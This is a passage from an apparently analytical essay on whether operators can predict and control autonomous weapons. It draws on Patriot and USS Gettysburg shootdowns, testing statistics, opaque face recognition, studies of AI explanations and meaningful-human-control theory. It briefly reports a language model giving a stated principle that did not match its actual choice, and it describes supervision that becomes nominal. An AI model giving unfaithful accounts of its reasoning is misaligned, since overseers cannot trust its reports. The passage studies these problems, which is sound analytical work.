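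Two of Bode and Watts's other cases are weaker evidence about automation, because outsiders do not know for certain which mode the weapons were in. In 2014 a Buk missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine and killed 298 people, and in 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably under manual control, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them.

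Both crews seem to have been cut off from information. A complete Buk battery includes a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but a launcher can fire without them, and the one in Ukraine apparently did. The Iranian operator could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. In both cases the weapon could still fire without the parts of the system that might have helped its crew identify the target. An operator who knows only how the complete system behaves may therefore be badly wrong about how an incomplete one will behave.

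Bode and Watts chose cases in which something went wrong, so we cannot infer from their study how often operators catch a machine's mistakes. But the failures have continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend-or-foe system had intermittent faults and its data link had repeatedly dropped out. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

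The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was failing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) stresses human causes, including too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

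In this case the ship's commanding officer decided to fire, and investigators found his decision wrong given everything he could have known. Keeping a person in charge did not solve the problem, because the equipment faults also left him poorly informed about the situation. The Navy later found the IFF software problem across its warships, so having a second ship with the same software confirm the target might not have helped much.

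### When the parts change during a mission

A Patriot battery has a known list of parts, even if some are missing when it is used. Armed forces can also connect many sensors, computers and weapons in a network, so that one drone finds a target, another confirms it and a third attacks. In a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other, these roles could pass from one drone to another as some run low on power or the enemy shoots them down. This makes the swarm harder to defeat, but also makes it harder to say which system the operator is supposed to predict.

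In September 2026 the United Nations expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other technology "operating together". An earlier draft had referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari takes this to mean components that a weapon needs in order to work (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). On that reading, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the system, because the battery can fire without it.

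The group's chair said that the new phrase means much the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together in a loose combination that nobody designed as a single weapon. The parts that detect, validate and attack a target may change with the circumstances. He concludes that the weapon system's combination of parts is not static and "cannot necessarily be determined in advance".

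Sari's point about what the definition covers matters just as much for prediction. A network of ten camera drones, five computers that can run the face recognition software, and four armed drones could combine one of each in 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 ways. If the cameras differ in quality or the computers run different software versions, an error rate measured on one combination may not apply to the other 199. If the network switches combinations once during a mission, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible sequences of two combinations.

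Handing a target from one drone to another can cause errors that neither would make alone. If the two drones' estimates of a man's position differ by three metres, and he is standing two metres from another person, the second drone may select that person instead.

Sensible rules can also interact badly. Suppose that each drone in a swarm flies towards any match that another drone reports, and accepts a slightly lower similarity score once another drone has reported the same person. The first rule points more cameras at the person, and the second lets the drones combine weak evidence. Together they could turn one false match into many, a problem that a trial with a single drone could not reveal. Each drone that arrives would accept a lower score than if it had received no report, much as the Patriot operators grew more confident with every report.

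A commander can reduce the problem by choosing the participating devices beforehand and forbidding substitutions. The force would lose some of the resilience that made the network attractive, but the operator would at least know which system's behavior to predict.

### What testing can prove

Testing a complex weapon as a whole is the most direct way to find out how it behaves, but a test record without failures is weaker evidence of how it will behave than most people would expect.

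If a weapon fails on a proportion *p* of missions, its chance of passing all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* for small failure rates. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a weapon that fails on one mission in a hundred would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty.

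Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more than four years at twenty flights a day. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier trials tested a somewhat different weapon.

A few hundred trials might not reveal that a missile system such as Patriot can shoot down friendly aircraft. If every coalition flight carried the same risk, a system that shot down one friendly aircraft in about 20,000 flights would make no errors in 300 test flights more than 98 per cent of the time. The real risk varied greatly from flight to flight, but most test programmes would still have had little chance of seeing such an accident.

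The 3/*n* limit also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. A drone's behaviour might depend on light, wind, height, crowd density, clothing, jamming, battery charge, the quality of the photograph, delays in the data link and the number of other drones nearby. If each of these ten conditions has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each combination once, at twenty a day, would take more than 140 years, and one trial gives very little information about how often the weapon fails in that combination.

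Engineers do not have to test every combination of settings. Many faults depend on just one or two conditions, and because each trial covers 45 pairs of settings, a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover all 720 pairs. This is a sensible way to find common faults, but the Tornado's loss involved a broken transmitter, missing codes, broad classification criteria, poor communications and a particular flight path. Covering every combination of five conditions would take at least 4⁵ = 1,024 trials, which would reveal such a fault only if the testers had included the right conditions. Bode and Watts cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that the possible interactions within a complex weapon, and between it and its surroundings, are too many to test.

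### Simulation, narrow tasks and simple surroundings

Engineers can reasonably argue that they don't need to test every combination, because they can simulate millions of missions cheaply, give the weapon one narrow task, and restrict its use to places where little can interfere with it.

Patriot's history partly supports them. Hawley traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once people had authorised it to begin, a computer largely controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable, because there was little at that altitude to mistake for a missile, and people would have accepted much greater risks in a nuclear war. Patriot's designers adapted the same control logic for the lower atmosphere, where it became dangerous because there are many friendly and civilian aircraft.

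The Army originally told its units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. It began using the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to direct each step of the engagement. Hawley believes that the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then cut crews' training and experience. A simple environment therefore makes a weapon predictable only while commanders keep using it there, and they are tempted to use it elsewhere after it succeeds.

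Simulation helps most with interactions that engineers already suspect. It could easily have shown that making launchers ready in automatic mode would cause them to fire, because that involves only a few settings and one order. A million simulated missions without an error would put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only under the conditions simulated. If the programmers left out radio interference, the result does not show what interference would do. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

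Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a database for each weapon, listing its autonomous functions, the outside networks it depends on, and the risks that arise when functions work together. Operators could use it to check which combinations someone had examined, though it would not include interactions that nobody had noticed.

Armed forces can also require human approval, but the delay can make a weapon too slow to use. After White's death, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. He considers highly automated air defence necessary against large missile attacks that would overwhelm human operators.

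Hawley also says that experts are very good at predicting what kinds of errors an automated system will lead to, but very weak at predicting when and how often they will happen. He had warned about the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Designers and commanders can use such warnings to decide where a weapon should never operate, but the warnings are much less useful to an operator who has to know whether a particular launch will kill the wrong person.

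The engineers' reply only partly works for the drone over the market. Searching for one face is a narrow task, and a commander could simplify the system by using a single drone with a fixed software version and no handovers. But no designer can simplify the street, where people cross paths, cover their faces and stand close together. The same drone sent to an isolated house, with good evidence that the fighter is there alone, would face far fewer combinations of conditions, and engineers could realistically test many of them.

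## How opaque algorithms limit prediction

Even when a single drone with fixed software identifies people by their faces, it uses a rule that nobody wrote. Engineers write the training program and choose the photographs, but training sets the millions of numbers, called weights, that the software uses to calculate a similarity score from an image. Anyone with access can read the weights, but nobody can tell from them whether the nose affects the score more than the chin.

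Researchers call such a system opaque, or a black box. Some opacity comes from secrecy, and some from users' lack of technical training. An armed force can reduce both by demanding access to the software and hiring people who understand it. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, worries more about opacity that comes from the neural network itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he argues that a neural network's calculations are so unlike human reasoning that no amount of mathematical knowledge would make them intelligible.

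### A rule that rests on the wrong cue

Training keeps whatever weights give right answers on the training photographs, even if those weights depend on something other than the face. In this invented example, engineers test two recognisers on footage in which the fighter always wears a checked scarf and nobody else wears one like it. Recogniser A scores only how similar the faces are. Recogniser B averages the similarity scores for the face and the scarf. Both report a match when the score reaches 0.75.

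| Person | Face | Scarf | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fighter in the trial | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A stranger in the trial | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The fighter in the market without his scarf | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| A stranger in the market with a similar scarf | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Neither recogniser makes a mistake in the trial, and B looks slightly better because it puts more distance between the fighter and the stranger. In the market, B misses the fighter and matches the stranger. The cause is easy to see here because the scarf has its own column. In a real network, the scarf's influence would be spread across many weights that also respond to other things.

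*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports non-identifiability of this kind in software that predicts whether people will find an image authentic. According to the paper, a model's performance does not show which features of an image it relies on, and models that perform alike can yield different explanations. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, raises the same worry about weapons in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), asking whether good test results can justify using a system that may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons.

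### Opacity is different from randomness

An algorithm can be hard to predict even when it isn't random. A face recogniser with fixed weights usually gives the same image the same score, but nobody can work out that score by looking at the image. This differs from a die, which everyone understands even though nobody can predict a single throw.

A deterministic system can still surprise its user, because the user does not know what image the camera will capture. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps unknown tunnels. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that nobody could foresee exactly what soldiers would do on such a mission either, and that the better question is whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs.

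People often have to run an opaque recogniser on an input to find out how it will score it. A slight change in the light might raise a stranger's score from 0.74 to 0.76, and neither the operator nor the designer could predict this. Testers therefore need many different images, because deterministic software gives the same result every time it runs on the same photograph.

Evidence from general-purpose AI models shows that a failure can be repeatable yet hard to foresee. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text and pictures, grouped into families of four close variants, and asked each model every question six times. These models are not the recognition systems used in weapons, and the researchers chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates do not apply to a drone.

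The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of getting all four variants of a question right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row, averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models grew when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries, but by 29.4 points on all 16.

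GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have had a 70 per cent chance (0.978¹⁶) of giving 16 right answers in 16 tries. The measured figure was 92.4 per cent, because the model nearly always failed on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

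Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. When one of the best 12 models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with just one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Testing only the other three would have given little warning of these failures.

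People's sense of what is easy was also a poor guide to how models would perform. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worst on the kinds of question people answered best, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception.

### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions

A recogniser's training photographs cover only some of the conditions in which it will be used. Engineers call the difference between training and use a data shift. It might come from a new camera, an unusual angle, smoke, or a partly hidden face. Wood accepts that no training can include every situation from every angle and in all weather, so even software that does not learn after launch may behave unexpectedly.

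The software may also give no sign that the conditions are unfamiliar. Take a classifier trained to recognise tanks, lorries and buses. It calculates a raw score for each category, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. In the usual formula, the share for category *i* is

e^(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of e^*z* over all the categories)

where *z* is the raw score. If a combine harvester, which appeared in none of the training images, gets raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the share for tank is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94 per cent. That figure means only that the software found the harvester much more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus. The percentages have to add up to 100 even when the right answer is not on the list.

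Designers can add a category for unknown objects, but they have to train the system on examples of it, and a new kind of object may resemble none of them.

### When a stated confidence is useful

Operators can use a confidence figure only if it matches how often the software is right. If a drone's software reports 90 per cent confidence 1,000 times and is right about 900 times, it is well calibrated. If it is right only 600 times, it is overconfident.

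Engineers calibrate software by comparing its scores with the results of a trial, so the calibration holds only in similar conditions. It can fail in a new place even if the software distinguishes the fighter from other people equally well there. Suppose that half the faces in the trial were the fighter's, and that 90 per cent of the faces with a particular score were his. His images were then nine times as likely as other people's to get that score. If only one in 1,000 passers-by at the market is the fighter, the operator's screen would still show 90 per cent for a person with that score, but the probability that the person is him would be about 0.9 per cent (odds of 9 to 999).

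Like an overall error rate, a confidence figure can be right on average but much too high at dusk or in a crowd. Well-calibrated software can also be bad at finding a particular person. If one of the thousand people in a market were the fighter, a program that gave each of them a 0.1 per cent chance of being the fighter would be perfectly calibrated but would not help to find the right person.

General-purpose models often give wrong answers without expressing doubt. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. They did not measure how often the models hedged on correct answers, so the study did not test calibration. Even so, the results mean that an operator should not treat a lack of hedging as evidence that an answer is correct.

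### Whether explanations help people predict

Developers often try to overcome opacity by having software explain its outputs. An explanation might be a heatmap highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most, a list of influential features, or a few sentences in plain language. Researchers can measure an explanation's value by testing how well people can predict what the software will do, which they call simulatability. The experiments below did not involve weapons or face recognition.

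In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed 32 students examples of a model's outputs and asked them to predict its outputs on new cases. The students then saw the same examples with explanations and tried again. For some students, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. For others, it used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students were right 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes.

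The researchers tested five kinds of explanation. Estimates of how much each feature had counted raised students' accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Showing a similar known case raised accuracy by almost 10 points when students predicted the effect of altering a case. These were the only statistically significant gains in 20 comparisons by type of data or type of test, and chance alone would produce about one such gain. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

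Seeing how a model works can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same estimates from the model, but only some saw its formula, which used either two features or eight.

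People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But in the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers pointed out that these flats were unusual. So a warning that a street is unlike the training data might help an operator more than a detailed account of the software, provided somebody or something can recognise that the street is different.

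The accuracy of the explanation also matters. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The AI classified each line by whether one stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the marking partly to one side. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback. Guessing would have been correct 50 per cent of the time.

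| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even among the 51 participants given perfect heatmaps, only 23 got at least 80 per cent right, and many of the others did little better than guess. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the true rule. People can apparently learn to predict a system without being able to say how it works, although some may have struggled to put the pattern into words. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show how much heatmaps help.

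People shown poor heatmaps also overestimated their understanding. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations in words had a similar effect on confidence. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with the answer from GPT-4, an older language model, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

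*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found clearer benefits, but with AI models making the predictions. It tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but between 5 and 15 per cent of them were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

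AI predictors may be poor substitutes for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that they can bypass the explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, AI judges gained roughly 15 to 30 points from explanations, far more than the human participants did. An AI judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

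States have removed explainability from the text they are negotiating at the United Nations, but lawyers and philosophers still disagree about whether it is necessary. Sullivan starts from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, which all call for human judgement. Wood and Boothby do not dispute these duties.

Sullivan then argues that commanders cannot make these judgements without knowing what information produced an output and how the software weighed it. If software flags a man as taking a direct part in hostilities and shows nothing else, the commander has no facts on which to base an independent view. This argument is convincing for a system that recommends targets to a person, but it applies less well to an autonomous weapon. The commander has to judge that attack before launch, when there is no output to explain, and so needs a forecast of whom the weapon will treat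 as a target.

Wood argues that soldiers can make that forecast from tested performance and experience. They learn when a weapon works and when it fails, and they do not have to be engineers to use it lawfully. He compares opaque weapons with combat dogs. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general, but a handler who has trained with one dog for years is much better at predicting what that dog will do. He proposes that soldiers train with particular AI systems in the same way.

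Baer and colleagues' results partly support Wood, since about half of the best predictors could not describe the rule. But those people practised on the same kind of lines they later had to classify, so their success does not show that they could have predicted the AI's response to something new.

The comparison with dogs has other limits. A dog's habits usually change slowly, whereas a software update can change how every drone in an army behaves overnight. People also have long experience of what dogs find difficult, but Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people's intuitions about what is difficult for AI can be badly wrong.

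Wood also doubts that explanations would help during an attack. If nobody supervises the weapon, nobody will read them. An explanation prepared beforehand would have to cover an unmanageable number of angles, temperatures and lighting conditions. If somebody does supervise the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, and a long one may take too much time. In one example Wood cites, software produced almost the same heatmap to explain classifying a photograph as a husky and classifying it as a flute.

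He cites the Vincennes shootdown as evidence that an explainable system would not have prevented a disaster caused by poor cooperation between people and machines. That conclusion seems hasty, because a display that explained why the airliner's track number had changed might have prompted the captain to check.

Sullivan's argument also depends on the claim that nobody can adequately explain these models' outputs. Boothby expects technical progress to make the models less opaque. But in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) warn that explanations of object detectors, including those used for target recognition, often get worse under data shift, when inputs differ from the training data. They give no measurements, but if they are right, explanations are least reliable in the conditions where an operator most needs them.

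### A portrait over a market stall

A hypothetical case shows how both trial results and the software's scores can mislead operators. A drone sent to attack a particular fighter has performed well in a thousand trial flights, none of which included a picture of him. On the day of the mission, someone hangs a large portrait of the fighter over a market stall. The software detects a face and gives it a score of 0.92, and the drone attacks the stall.

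The trial record contains nothing about portraits, so an experienced handler would probably foresee the mistake only after seeing the drone react to a poster. Wood could reply that a responsible commander should use the drone only where people can predict its behaviour. But the street would look ordinary to most people, and someone would first have to realise that the portrait mattered.

An explanation of the match would not help much either. A heatmap would highlight the eyes and nose in the portrait, as it might for a correct match, and nobody would be there to see it. It would help the operator more to know that the camera produces a flat image and the software does not check for depth. The operator could learn this without interpreting the weights, and it would warn them that faces on posters, television screens and printed T-shirts could also cause false matches.

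Explanations are more useful for finding the scarf problem before launch. If a heatmap repeatedly highlights scarves, designers can add strangers in scarves to the trials and retrain the software. Wood accepts that explanations help with design and fault investigation, which is a good reason to require them during development, even if the operator never sees one.

Boothby points out that opacity can also make mistakes harder to learn from. When a person makes one, others can usually identify what went wrong, but with AI this may be impossible or take too long. Wood notes that people are also opaque and cannot always say how they know something. Even so, investigators can ask a soldier what he saw, whereas they may have to reconstruct a drone's mistake from its recordings.

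Boothby thinks states will demand more trustworthiness where mistakes would do more harm. A commander could then assume that an issued weapon is lawful within the limits set by its legal review. Boothby wants testers to check whether a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, but he adds that a system can get a task wrong while working as designed. The drone that attacks the portrait would be such a case, so the operator could expect a warning only if the testers had considered posters.

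## What operators need in order to keep control

Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss what an operator must know as part of "meaningful human control". Article 36 began promoting the phrase in 2013, and it caught on partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant. Theorists have since tried to define what it requires, but they disagree about how much any one person has to know.

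### What the main accounts ask people to know

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) take it as widely agreed that a machine should not apply force without any human control. In their view, someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They say the user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. The operator of the market drone would therefore have to know that the commander wants the fighter dead and his neighbours unharmed, what makes the drone fire, and who is in the street this afternoon.

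Roff and Moyes also ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, a chance to intervene in time, and people who will answer for the result. They accept that how much of each is enough is partly a political choice. The operator must also act while the information is still relevant. An operator who launches at four o'clock on an informant's report from noon may understand the drone perfectly and still have little control over whom it attacks.

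Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) of Article 36 write in *Predictability & understanding technology* that to understand a weapon's technology, users must be able to explain before launch which outside conditions will trigger force, though they need not read its code. Users cannot meet this requirement if the target profile changes after activation. They may also fail to meet it if a neural network learned the profile and all they can say is that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks.

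This test could rule out most face recognition, even though the experiments on explanations suggest that people can sometimes predict what a system will do without being able to describe its rule.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in a 2018 paper. "Tracking" requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human reasons for and against an attack. If a fighter raises his hands to surrender, the reason for attacking him is gone, but a drone that identifies targets only by their faces will still attack him. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their responsibility for it. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they drew on theories of free will in which people are responsible for an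 action only if they can weigh moral reasons and change what they do because of them.

A designer could satisfy the tracing condition even if the operator knew very little. Control over the market drone would then be weak, because the designer understands the software but doesn't know who is in the street. Someone has to combine both kinds of knowledge before launch.

Other theorists would set different standards of control for different weapons. They want humans to have enough control to catch a weapon's mistakes, to keep somebody criminally answerable, and to leave decisions about killing to a moral agent. They distinguish five levels of control, from a person who selects every target to a program that selects and attacks targets alone. By default, a person would have to choose each target, but states could agree on exceptions, such as letting a person merely supervise a system that only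 shoots down missiles. A weapon could act alone only if its area and time of operation were so limited that a human had effectively chosen its targets. Operators would have to know which rule applied to their weapon. The rule would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates, and whether it loiters, learns or works in a swarm.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines many earlier proposals into five parts: awareness, weaponeering (choosing and setting up a weapon for a particular target), context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings guides the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits together make prediction possible. Awareness fails if people do not understand the system, trust it too much, or know too little about where it is operating.

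A commander who cannot predict what a drone will do in a crowded street may find it easier to choose an hour when the street is nearly empty than to keep studying the drone.

### Limits set before launch

The ICRC wants limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, what types of target it attacks, and how many engagements it carries out. These limits are people's main means of controlling the weapon before they activate it.

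Limits on place and time reduce the number of people the weapon could mistake for its target. Suppose 300 people an hour walk down the market street, and the drone has a 1 in 1,500 chance of falsely matching each of them to the fighter. The chance of at least one false match in an hour is about 18 per cent. If an informant knows that the fighter will cross the street between 3:00 and 3:10, operators can limit the drone to those ten minutes. Only 50 people would then pass, and the chance of a false match would fall to about 3 per cent with the same software.

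Limiting the types of target a weapon can attack rules out whole kinds of mistake. A commander who switches off every target profile except one type of military radar no longer has to worry that the weapon will mistake a bus for a target.

A cap on the number of engagements limits the harm if everybody has misjudged the weapon, though it does not make any strike more accurate. If a fault makes a drone match every face it sees, lowering the cap from twenty engagements to one reduces the possible wrongful strikes from twenty to one. Unlike an error rate, which is useful only if someone has measured it properly, a cap works without that measurement.

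Roff and Moyes argue that a weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They worry that armed forces could otherwise define "attack" so broadly that one order would cover strikes far apart in place and time, even if the commander knew almost nothing about them. A limit of one engagement per launch would suit the market drone, but it would make a gun that defends a ship against a volley of missiles useless.

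None of these limits adjusts to changes after it is set, such as a wedding party turning into the street. To respond to such a change, either a person has to be watching or the weapon has to be able to recognise it.

### When supervision becomes nominal

An operator who understands the situation and has a working abort button may still have too little time to use it. For example, a drone might alert its operator when it finds a match and strike ten seconds later unless the operator aborts.

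| Step | Seconds needed | Time since the match |
|---|---|---|
| The alert and picture reach the operator's screen | 1 | 1 |
| The operator notices the alert and turns to it | 3 | 4 |
| The operator compares the face with the photograph | 5 | 9 |
| The operator looks for bystanders and signs of surrender | 4 | 13 |
| The operator decides and presses the abort button | 2 | 15 |
| The order reaches the drone | 1 | 16 |

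If the operator finished all these checks before aborting, the order would arrive at least six seconds after the drone had struck. To stop the drone, the operator would have to press the button by the ninth second, before starting to look for bystanders. An operator who aborted whenever the checks were incomplete would stop nearly every attack, including the correct ones, and would probably come under pressure to let the drone proceed. The force could truthfully report that a human had supervised every strike, even if the operators had not had time to finish the checks.

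The operator's control depends heavily on what the drone does if the operator does not respond. If the drone needed approval before firing, it would not strike when the operator ran out of time, but it would no longer be an autonomous weapon. Designers could instead make it wait 30 seconds before firing. That would leave time for the checks, but the fighter might go indoors, or the tracker might confuse him with someone else.

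Supervising several drones makes the problem worse. Suppose one operator watches four drones, and each raises alerts at random, about one every two minutes. While the operator spends 14 seconds on one alert, there is about a 30 per cent chance that another drone raises one. If the data link is lost, the operator can no longer abort the attack, so the operator must know beforehand whether the drone will then continue the attack or abandon it.

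Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that live supervision works badly when there are many machines, or when they act too fast or too slowly. The supervisor of an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots, for example, has almost nothing to pay attention to. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work through the machine's behaviour in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and then authorise particular actions in advance.

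The comparison is weak in one respect, because a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's would concern strangers who never agreed to it. The rehearsal may be the more useful part of the proposal, since it would let people see how the machine behaves at a speed they can follow. But a directive written in advance would still not cover situations that nobody had thought to simulate, such as a wedding party.

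### How operators learn about a weapon, and how knowledge gets lost

Operators learn about a weapon from training, documents and the interface, usually a screen with controls. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR study, uses a standard model in which awareness of a situation has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. An operator might perceive that the drone has found a match at the north end of the street. The operator would also need to understand that the match is based on a half-covered face and that the crowd around the man is a funeral, and to foresee that the drone will fire just as the mourners reach him. A green box and a score on a screen help the operator perceive the match, but not understand it or foresee what the drone will do.

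A simpler display does not necessarily help. Several specialists Puscas interviewed think a simple display often hides a system's complexity without reducing it. A good interface should let the operator observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. For the market drone, the interface might show the reference photograph beside the live picture, indicate how much of the face is visible, and mark the last moment at which the operator can still abort the attack.

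Training has to cover the system's weaknesses as well as its controls. Puscas warns that people tend to treat a new interface like the one they used before. Research on cars has identified a dangerous point between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is handling more than it is. Operators could easily make the same mistake with a drone that needs approval in one mode but not in another, much as Patriot crews had trouble with automatic mode. If the software keeps learning after operators have been trained, it may no longer behave as it did when they practised with it.

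Information can also be lost between the developer and the operator, even if nobody lies. Suppose the developer's test report gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 at a threshold of 0.75 when version 3.1 of the software is tested on clear frontal photographs. In the manual, this becomes "high-confidence identification". In the commander's briefing, it becomes a claim that the drone recognises named individuals, and the operator sees a green box around a face. The operator no longer has the threshold, software version or test conditions, which they need to judge the match.

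One specialist told Puscas that engineers often highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Units also have to report the problems they find. If one unit finds that the drone reacts to posters, the developer needs to know, and so does every other unit before it launches its own drones.

People can lose vital information in this way even without an autonomous weapon. In a study for CNA (2018), an American research organisation, Larry Lewis describes a case from Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010. Analysts watching video from a drone reported seeing children with a convoy. They could speak only to the drone's crew, who gave the troops on the ground a more threatening description. The troops had to decide whether to attack without knowing that the analysts had seen children. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

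An armed force could reduce such losses by requiring a short document that stays with the weapon from the test range to the launch site. It would list the software version, the threshold, the test conditions, the known causes of mistakes, and what happens if the link fails. Operators also need to receive the developer's answers to their questions about crowds, lookalikes and covered faces.

### Experiments on trust in machines

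Even a well-informed operator may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, an error called automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

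People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But it was often reasonable for participants to take advice, because on average they had correctly identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin.

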